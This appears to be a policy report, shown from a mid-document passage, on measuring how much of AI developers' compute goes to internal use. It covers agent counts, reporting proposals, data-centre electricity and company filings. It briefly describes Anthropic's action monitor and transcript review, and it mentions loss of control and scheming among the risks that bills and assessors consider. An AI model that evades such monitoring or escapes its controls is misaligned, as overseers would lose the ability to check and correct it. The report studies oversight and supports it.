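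Even a perfect rating wouldn't measure compute, because the index describes how people and AI divide the work. An agent that drafts experiment plans may need a few chip-hours, while one that generates training data may need millions. If Claude took the lead on drafting experiment plans, the index would rise but Anthropic's compute use would hardly change.

#### Thirty thousand agents

A count of agents looks closer to a measure of use, but it doesn't show how much compute the agents use. Thirty thousand agents running throughout August's 744 hours would make about 22 million agent-hours. These don't convert directly to accelerator-hours, because chips normally serve many requests at once and an agent spends much of its time waiting for a program to finish. If each agent occupied a tenth of a chip on average, the group would use about 2 million accelerator-hours, or 2% of the compute of a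 company the size of the invented developer. If each occupied two chips, it would use 45 million, or 45%.

The count also leaves out Anthropic's other internal platforms and the experiments that agents start, even though an agent using a tenth of a chip may launch a job that uses a thousand chips.

Anthropic published the agent count as part of its figures on oversight. An online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Since it flags one or two transcripts per thousand, the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. That number gives a sense of scale, but it can't be used to measure compute because a transcript may be a few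 lines or a day's work.

#### The share of code

Another drawback of Amodei's figure of about 90%, which Kwon and Casper cite, is that it can rise by only another ninth, while the compute that agents use could grow tenfold. It also counts only the code an agent finally wrote. One agent may read thousands of files and run a hundred tests to change a single line, while another may write a thousand lines of routine code in a minute.

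#### Shares of compute within research

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Safety's share of the research compute that AI agents directed was about 12%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative.

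These figures imply that agents directed at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, though Anthropic didn't state the share directly. If agents directed a fraction *x* of research compute, the safety work they directed used 0.12*x* of the total. This can't exceed the 0.06 that went to all safety work, so *x* is at most about 0.5. The limit would change if the two estimates undercounted safety work to different degrees.

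Research compute is only part of Anthropic's total compute. If Anthropic spent 30% of its compute on research and development, the agents directed at most 15% of the total, and if it spent 70%, they directed at most 35%. Publishing the percentage spent on research and development would have let readers calculate this limit. The resulting figure would still have included training runs and experiments that agents directed, so it would not have measured only Claude's work for Anthropic.

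#### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI compares how long agents run with how long people work in its research organisation. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff, and the data cover most but not all use of coding agents.

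Running time, like a count of agents, doesn't show how much of a chip each agent uses. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock add up to 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, but that total can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of 3.1 without knowing how many people are at work in its research organisation.

The dollar figures are a closer measure of compute, because companies price tokens partly according to what they cost to produce. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Multiplying the median by the headcount would badly understate the total, since the heaviest users account for much of it. The prices also include whatever profit OpenAI makes on outside sales. An outsider could estimate internal inference reasonably well from the organisation's total spending and OpenAI's cost per chip-hour, but OpenAI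 published neither.

OpenAI tracks chip allocation directly when it chooses to. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted Astra work to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

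The total for these workloads had barely changed, but a reader who knew only about Astra would have thought that training had more than halved. OpenAI concludes that compute under new restrictions moves to other uses. This is a good reason for a reporting rule to cover all of a developer's compute. A rule limited to one class of model or one kind of work would record a fall without showing how the chips were being used instead.

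### Objections to disclosure

Developers probably worry most about trade secrets. Chan and colleagues rate compute distribution as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity, and they note that many developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. Competitors might also infer from a sudden change in the distribution that a large training run had begun, months before the resulting model came out.

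Charnock and colleagues would address this by having developers publish normalised figures and share the details confidentially, but percentages hide less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents a public tool that estimates the total compute of five leading developers. If OpenAI announced that 15% of its compute went to internal inference, anyone could multiply that by Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents and get about 260,000 H100-equivalents. Readers can also learn more by combining published percentages. For example, they can calculate from OpenAI's three figures on the August restrictions that other models had been using about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra, so Astra had about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute in question.

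It isn't clear how much this would hurt anyone. Competitors would learn how a company divides its chips, but not what its researchers had discovered with them. The rows in the question above are also so broad that a new pre-training run would be counted together with ordinary experiments.

A recent outside review shows how a company can use the same objection to withhold much more. Anthropic invited the non-profit evaluator METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

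One conclusion was that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, a public summary with private details, but here it left the public to take the conclusion largely on trust. McCandlish's reason is much stronger for withholding an explanation of which techniques speed up research than for withholding a quarterly percentage of chip-hours.

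#### Encouraging rivals to race

Summaries do less to address the risk that publishing a shift of compute to internal work would push competitors to follow. For figures that a developer can't safely summarise, Charnock and colleagues would rely on confidential reports to regulators or non-disclosure agreements with third parties.

The companies' own announcements weaken this objection. A competitor that reads about 30,000 agents, or about agents outworking humans three to one, already has plenty of reason to speed up, and a compute share would add little. Dean and Larsen expect disclosure to help if companies have agreed to slow down, because published shares could reassure each company that the others were keeping to the agreement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether such an agreement exists. Confidential reporting seems safer without an agreement, but it would remove much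 of the benefit if there were one.

Another reply is to delay publication. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell auditors and regulators at once how an internal model relates to their public ones, and publish the information after a short wait. A compute share could be reported the same way, but the wait would have to be short. OpenAI's agents went from less running time than its researchers to three times as much in about two and a half months, so a figure published six months late could be out of date.

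#### Burden

Some questions would take more work to answer than others. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering, are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They would ask for new scores only at major updates, or every 90 days if that comes sooner, and they note that developers already report such scores when they release a model. They did not estimate the staff time needed for the whole list, but they expect most of it to go into the first report, when a developer must inventory its internal models.

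Compute use should be one of the easier things for developers to report. Chan and colleagues expect that frontier developers already track it meticulously, to control costs and because large training runs need chips reserved months ahead. OpenAI reported weekly changes in GPU allocation by class of model to a tenth of a percent, which suggests that at least one company does. Agreeing on common categories would be harder than collecting the data, since each company organises its research differently.

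#### Reputation

A developer that disclosed that its agents ran for days without supervision, or that nobody reviewed most changes to its training code, could expect criticism and perhaps investigation. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidential reporting solves only part of this problem, because the regulator may be the one to object. They think developers still gain from finding a bad practice before it causes an accident. A developer might reasonably answer that it can look for bad practices without telling anyone. Pressure to publish could discourage it from looking if it would have to disclose what it found.

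Voluntary disclosure has the opposite bias. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish results that help with marketing and recruitment and to leave out weaker ones. A high figure for AI-led research advertises the product that did the research, so companies have reason to volunteer it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might instead understate how far they had automated if regulators began to act on such figures.

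## Proposals to report training runs, computing clusters and cloud customers to governments

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful AI models report on them. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In January 2024, twenty months before California passed SB 53, the department began a mandatory survey of developers that covered models still in training. It proposed making the reports quarterly in September 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

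Most proposals since then also measure things too big to hide easily, such as a training run, a cluster, a cloud contract or a data centre's electricity supply. These figures could provide much of the denominator of the non-market share, but very little of the numerator.

### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal would have required a report for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or for acquiring or building a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and a network faster than 300 gigabits a second connecting its machines. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

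The proposed duty applied to American citizens, residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It had no revenue test, and BIS wrote that "company" could include universities and research centres. It applied whether or not the developer released the model. The New York trading firm imagined earlier, which trains a frontier model for its own analysts and sells nothing, would have had to report. In this respect, the proposal covered more internal development than the state laws that followed it.

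A company would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing its activities in the quarter and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company whose reportable activity stopped would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. That requirement would have made it easier for BIS to know which companies had reportable activity, at least among those that had reported once, because it could have noticed a missing email.

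BIS expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds. It estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

#### What the figures would have covered

The invented developer from earlier sections runs 137,000 H100 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 1.4 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. It would have had to report the cluster if the chips were all on one fast network. If it had split them evenly between two separate sites, each site would have reached only 0.7 × 10^20, below the reporting threshold. But each would have been over the threshold at the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it didn't specify which precision to use.

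A report on the cluster would have given BIS the developer's capacity, which it could have used to estimate the 100 million accelerator-hours a month in the ledger. A report on a training run would have covered some of the ledger's training rows. The definition of training included any process by which a model learns from data, so it covered reinforcement learning but probably not synthetic data generation, because the model producing the data isn't learning from it.

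The proposal did not mention inference. Even if BIS had learned the hours in both training rows, it could only have subtracted those 30 million hours from the total. The remaining 70 million would have combined 55 million hours of service to customers and governments with 15 million hours of work for the developer's own staff and agents.

BIS could still have asked companies about their internal AI use. The proposal listed four topics for its questions: training and development activities and how the company secured them, who held the model's weights, the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. It also said the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Agents that write training code are arguably part of "developing" a model. BIS also had long experience collecting figures through its surveys of other industries, which cover production, research spending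 and investment. Adding a question about compute allocation would have required no new procedure, and the answers would have stayed confidential.

#### After the revocation

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and proposals, listed the rule as unfinalised in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the executive order that had mandated it. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about the industries on which national defence depends. The revocation didn't affect that power, so a president could order a similar survey without a new law as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

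The survey would need a defence justification. BIS argued that weapons makers and other defence contractors would increasingly build on these models, so the government needed to know who was developing them and how reliable and secure they were. That is a reasonable argument for asking about safety tests but a less obvious one for asking how many chip-hours a company's coding agents use. An official could answer that the speed of AI development depends partly on those agents.

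### What cloud companies could report

Cloud providers have records of the developers that rent chips from them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using such records to find foreign customers who might be training dangerous models. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had 15 days to report a transaction after learning that it could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

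The department hadn't finalised this rule either when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on model training but not for the identity checks, which also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. Neither part would have measured much of the non-market share, because the rule didn't cover American developers renting from American cloud companies, and a report on a foreign customer would have covered one training job.

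On 16 November 2026 the department again addressed foreign renters, with an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rule aims to control access, and any figures it produced would show who rents chips abroad but little about how a developer divides its computing at home.

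#### Usage reports and audits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a broader version, in which governments would start from the federal requirements of the time and could tighten each of them. For data centres and cloud jobs, auditors of the largest sites would next receive continuing, detailed but anonymised usage reports. Inspectors might later visit to check that the chips matched the reports. Governments could make access to advanced chips conditional on taking part, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate.

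Belfield wants these reports to reveal undeclared training runs. To detect those, an auditor needs to know little more than whether a chip is busy, and he favours methods that reveal nothing about the content of the work. To measure the non-market share, an auditor would also need to know whose work the chip is doing, and anonymising the reports could remove even the developer's name. A stable code for each customer would preserve the total for each developer without publishing its identity, but the reports would still not show how that total divides by use.

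#### What a provider can see

Cloud companies know a good deal about their customers' computing without reading any of their data.

| Provider's record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Who rents, which chips, how many and for how long | What the chips are doing |
| Traffic between chips | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job, as in a large pre-training run | Whether smaller jobs serve customers, staff or reinforcement learning |
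| Traffic to and from the internet | How much data comes in and goes out | Who sent a request, if the developer passes everything through its own servers |
| Sales of the developer's model through the cloud company's own service | How much those customers use the model | What the developer does with the same model elsewhere |

The second row can separate one big training run from inference fairly well, but it works badly for the rows of the ledger that matter most here. An agent fixing the developer's training code and a chatbot answering a customer both run on small groups of chips that produce text, and much of reinforcement learning looks the same. A cloud provider could tell them apart by reading the work, but customers pay partly on the understanding that it won't, and some encrypt their data while the chips are using it.

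Adding up the bills is easier but still gives an incomplete total. Suppose the invented developer rents 35 million of its monthly hours from one cloud company and 25 million from another, and runs the remaining 40 million on chips it owns. Neither company knows the total. A regulator that received both reports could add them to get 60 million, unless one company rented some of its chips from the other, in which case the same hours would appear twice. If the developer ran its staff's agents on its own machines for security, the cloud records would contain none of the 15 million hours of internal work.

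A duty on cloud companies to report their customers would produce no information about a developer that owns all its data centres, because that developer has no cloud provider. Google rents out chips and also uses its own to develop Gemini, but its researchers' use involves no sale and no foreign customer to identify. A rule could treat a company's own research division as a customer, and Google presumably keeps internal accounts that would make this possible. That would be a rule about developers, though, and an official could just as well ask the developer directly for those accounts.

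The reliability of reports from cloud companies also depends on the companies' honesty. US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, as Lau and colleagues recount.

Export licences offer a rough check on computing capacity abroad. Records released that month showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, so counting the approved chips as working ones would have greatly overstated the buyers' capacity.

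### Electricity as a measure of compute

Electricity use is an attractive thing to report because a data centre's supplier also has a record of it. The EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, use of renewable energy and some measures of capacity. A European database publishes totals, but the figures for individual sites stay confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, so the reports leave out some government use.

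American figures are patchier. The federal Energy Information Administration collects data on electricity sales from utilities, but it groups most data centres with offices and shops as commercial customers. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and the agency abandoned the survey within weeks. In 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions.

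A bill in Congress from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make data centres disclose their emissions and energy and water use, and would tie their tax benefits to efficiency standards, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

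#### From megawatts to accelerator-hours

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Its share of the servers, network equipment and cooling roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable round figure for a whole site. Suppose the invented developer's only data centre reports a maximum power of 192 megawatts:

192,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 137,000 chips

137,000 chips × 730 hours ≈ 100 million accelerator-hours a month

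This is the developer's whole ledger total, calculated from a single figure that the local utility would also know. Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate OpenAI's fleet from the company's disclosed power. The total is an upper limit because the site can't run more H100s than this at full speed, and the developer gets less computing done if some chips are idle, switched off or waiting for data.

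A year's metered energy would lower the upper estimate of how much a site's chips were used, since a site that used 60% of the electricity it could have used can't have run at full capacity all year. But a chip's electricity use isn't proportional to how busy it is, so the meter wouldn't give an exact number of hours of use.

The ceiling also depends on the type of chip. Belfield cites a projection that a single training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Even 10 million, the low end, would leave only 0.5 kilowatts for each. Chips that efficient would let the 192-megawatt site hold 384,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the earlier figure, so a regulator who knew only the site's power could be wrong by that much. Asking operators which chips they have installed could fix this.

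Nothing similar fixes how the compute is divided among uses. Suppose the developer moves 30 million chip-hours a month from ordinary customers to its own staff and agents. The staff and agents' share of its compute rises from 15% to 45%, and the ordinary customers' share falls from 45% to 15%. The site still has 137,000 chips and a maximum power of 192 megawatts. The electricity bill might change a little, because some kinds of work use chips harder than others, but nobody could work out the new division from that change.

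The reporting threshold also affects the ceiling. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the EU's 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to roughly 360 H100s, which would cover some university clusters. The 50-megawatt threshold in the Barragán and Beyer bill corresponds to about 36,000. The hypothetical developer could stay below the bill's threshold by spreading its chips over five sites of 38 megawatts each, although this would probably cost more than an annual environmental report.

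A site may also house several companies. If a cloud company's data centre holds three developers and a bank, its power figure gives an upper limit on the computing all four can do together. To work out a developer's total from facility reports, a regulator would need to know each site's tenants and the power allotted to each. This information is commercially sensitive and is not needed for environmental reporting.

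### Bills in Congress

None of the federal bills whose contents are public would have developers report how they divide their compute. The bills below will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

| Bill | What it would require | Which part of the share it would supply | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
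| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10^26 operations take part in a federal testing programme | None | Introduced September 2025; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers register every year and summarise internal-use risk every three months | None | Introduced July 2026; one of its authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep a way to shut advanced systems down | None | Introduced July 2026 |
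| AI Systems Transparency Act | AI companies disclose data collection and safeguards when they release or substantially change a model | None | Introduced September 2026 |
| Barragán and Beyer's data centre bill | AI data centres above 50 megawatts report every year | A ceiling on the total | Pending in late November 2026 |
| Warner's data centre bill | Data centres disclose energy, water and emissions | A ceiling on the total | Introduced July 2026 |

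#### A ban that stops at the company's door

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), written by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the strictest of the developer bills before the U.S. Congress. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would ban the deployment of any such system whose developer had not complied with the programme's rules. The penalty would be $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to *S. 2938*, LegiSletter's summary of the bill.

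The scope of the ban depends on the word "deploy", which the text published by the U.S. Congress defines as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, but giving the model to employees or running copies of it on the company's own research does not, regardless of scale.

The definition of a developer is wider, since it includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A company with a large unreleased model could therefore be covered and might have to take part in the programme. But the main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which would not affect a company that has no plan to release it. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside a company, however capable or risky. They find this odd because the bill directs officials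 to test for scheming and loss of control, which are most likely to appear in systems with wide internal permissions.

Under the bill, officials could ask for code, training data and model weights, which is more than any of the state laws allows, but they would need to know whom to ask. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, praises the bill for giving government the situational awareness to follow a fast-changing field. That praise is fair for released systems, but officials' awareness of unreleased ones would depend mostly on developers' goodwill, and the bill would not give them a figure for the computing those systems used.

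#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much closer to the state laws. Like them, it defines a frontier model by 10^26 training operations and requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. It also requires a summary of the risks from internal use, either quarterly or on another schedule that the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI security accepts. Like the state laws, it does not require developers to report tokens, accelerator-hours or the number of agents.

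The bill defines large developers differently, as those that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, but not the cost of serving customers. At $1.95 an hour, the invented developer's 30 million hours a month of training and synthetic data work would cost about $2.1 billion over three years, so the developer would meet the spending threshold even without counting salaries.

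To apply this test, a company has to separate the cost of making models from the cost of selling them, which is a crude version of the division a compute ledger would make. But the registration statement doesn't require the company to disclose the resulting figure. Like New York's, it requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A weaker revenue condition also remains, so a laboratory that sold nothing would still not be a large developer.

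Some of the bill's other powers could reveal compute figures. The Under Secretary must review every internal-use summary, which California's office need not do, and may make rules on the format of reports. Requiring a field for quarterly accelerator-hours would be a format rule in the ordinary sense, but a developer would probably object that it imposed a new duty.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably fall into this group. The assessor would have to report at least every six months, cover internal use, and have access to any unredacted records it reasonably required. An assessor estimating how likely a model was to escape its controls would have good reason to ask how many copies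 were running, and could choose to include the answer in its report to the Under Secretary.

The bill would also require developers to report more of the incidents that SB 53 missed. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report such an incident and state whether it was associated with internal use.

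Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the start of December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Depending on their wording, these requirements could produce the first federal figures on how developers use AI to build AI.

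Trahan's office had said that the original bill would bring the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, which would probably have ended any chance of New York's office writing its own rule on compute. The rewritten bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a stricter New York rule could survive. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring point out that they will not hold the White House, which makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

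#### Bills about products and agents

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that two Democratic and two Republican senators had proposed the AI Systems Transparency Act, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Companies would disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. They would update these disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one. The bill focuses on protecting customers, who already have some power over the product, and offers little on AI use that has no customers.

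WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills that bear on agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems. A company can't reliably shut down agents it hasn't counted, so complying might force it to keep an inventory, but the government wouldn't automatically receive it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for discovering, tracking and monitoring agents. Developers that followed such guidelines in their own laboratories would have a register of agents and could record the chip-hours each one used. The Stop Rogue AI Act had no formal text in Congress when WLRN described it.

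### Proposals on automated AI research and inference

The reporting proposals that come closest to covering internal AI use are in policy papers. In August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that developers report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they have automated AI research and development. The government would receive these reports in confidence and publish an aggregate report every year. It would examine developers itself at first, and accredited private verifiers would later take over more of the checking.

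This meets several of the conditions for a useful rule. The quarterly dates are fixed, the trigger doesn't depend on release, and the developer can't wait three months to report a large change. The public would learn something from the aggregate without seeing any one company's figures.

The filing's measure of automation would depend on how the government defined the term. Anthropic's index of the work that Claude "leads" would be a natural basis for the definition, but it doesn't measure compute. If the filing included the accelerator-hours of agents and the developer's total, the government would have most of the narrow share. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the group's framework in October, as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The framework remains a proposal,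 and no agency is bound to act on it.

*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, puts more weight on public information. Two of its 23 recommendations concern transparency. Companies and industry bodies would publish information on trends and risks in automated research, and Congress would legislate on how developers manage those risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The paper also proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. That funding might matter more for measurement than another disclosure requirement, since someone has to be able to judge whether reported figures are plausible.

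METR addressed inference more directly in its comment on the federal AI Action Plan, suggesting that the government prepare to require reports on "training runs and deployments above some threshold of scale" if circumstances warranted it. It also suggested that the government measure how much the leading developers rely on AI in their own research. A threshold on deployments would be new because a developer could cross it just by running more copies of a finished model.

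Such a threshold would need a unit, a period and a definition of deployment. Suppose it were 5 million accelerator-hours a month for any one model. If the hypothetical developer's coding agent accounted for most of the 15 million hours of staff-and-agent work, it would cross the threshold, and the developer would have to report a model that no customer had seen. If the same work were spread over four models at 3.75 million hours each, none would cross it, so the threshold would have to apply to the combined hours of a developer's internal models. If Congress borrowed the definition of deployment from California, New York or either of the two developer bills, internal use would never count.

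## Company accounts and share-sale documents as a record of compute spending

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its revenue and costs, whether or not any AI law covers it. Compute makes up much of an AI developer's costs. The accounts separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, which is close to the division a regulator would want. But they normally put a developer's use of its own models under the same heading as training.

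### Where internal use falls

American companies usually sort their expenses by purpose. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver what it sold, including the chips used to serve paying customers. Research and development (R&D) covers the search for new knowledge and its use in new or much improved products. Most other costs fall under sales and marketing or under general and administrative expenses.

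Spending on pre-training, failed experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data belongs in R&D because it goes towards future products. An engineer's coding agent is also an R&D expense, since accountants generally charge a tool to the department that uses it. A company lawyer's use of the model is therefore an administrative expense, and an agent that answers customers' support requests adds to cost of revenue. A developer may decide that these smaller amounts aren't worth separating and leave them all in R&D. Either way, no line in the accounts corresponds to internal use. American accounts use the term "internal-use software", but it includes software that a company runs on its own servers to provide a paid service, such as a chatbot.

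Free users are another problem, because developers don't have to count the cost of serving them as a cost of revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* puts Anthropic's 2024 gross margin (the share of revenue left after server costs) at minus 94% for paying users alone and minus 109% with free users included.

### What four developers' figures contain

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses stated how much of their R&D spending went to compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the amounts at $141 million for MiniMax, from October 2024 to September 2025, and $216 million for Zhipu, from July 2024 to June 2025. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute from cloud companies, so its figure should be complete. Zhipu's figure, which Denain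 and Wu converted from yuan, covers only fees to outside providers and leaves out the hardware Zhipu owns.

The final training runs of released models took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Zhipu's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and presumably the staff's own AI use. The prospectus figures don't separate these uses.

Serving customers took a small part of the computing at both MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and spent $253 million on R&D, according to Taibo, a Chinese news site. Its gross profit of $20 million implies a cost of revenue of about $59 million. Even if all of that was compute, it would be about 30% of the company's compute spending, although the periods for the two figures differ by three months. Zhipu earned 724 million yuan in 2025 and made an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan,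 which Caixin Global (2026) attributes to high spending on research and computing.

OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, and has postponed the sale to 2027. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 compute spending from documents that investors saw in September of that year, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. It combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them, giving an R&D total of $5 billion, or 74% of all compute spending. With a three-year schedule, the share would be 77%. Epoch later cited a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's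 R&D compute in 2025.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 financial statement public. It showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors on AI companies' finances.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. In October it reported its first profit since listing, which the newsletter *AI* (Parekh 2026) attributes to its AI business. But Epoch AI notes that SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Its AI results therefore probably combine rent from competitors with the cost of its own models, and a profit on that total is weak evidence of how xAI uses its chips.

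The fullest public record so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate how the company divides its compute spending.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | What the figure contains |
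|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | Training and research, partly projected |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Fees to outside compute providers |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Cloud services |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | Training, research and internal use, as estimated by Tom's Hardware |

### Anthropic's research share, worked through

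In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. Its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves the research share:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

$5.93 billion ÷ $8.95 billion ≈ 66%

This share is a minimum because the calculation subtracts all of the cost of revenue, some of which may not be compute, and $0.64 billion for free users, who may have cost less. If free users cost nothing, the share would be 73%. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least 52%. Serving customers, including free users, therefore took at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, although its revenue was 14 times its level a year earlier.

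The $5.93 billion pays for training and experiments as well as internal use, so the 66% is not the share of internal use. The table shows two hypothetical ways of dividing the $5.93 billion, both consistent with the figures in the calculation.

| Billions of dollars | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and experiments | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.50 | 1.74 |
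| Claude's work for staff and as an agent | 0.43 | 2.69 |
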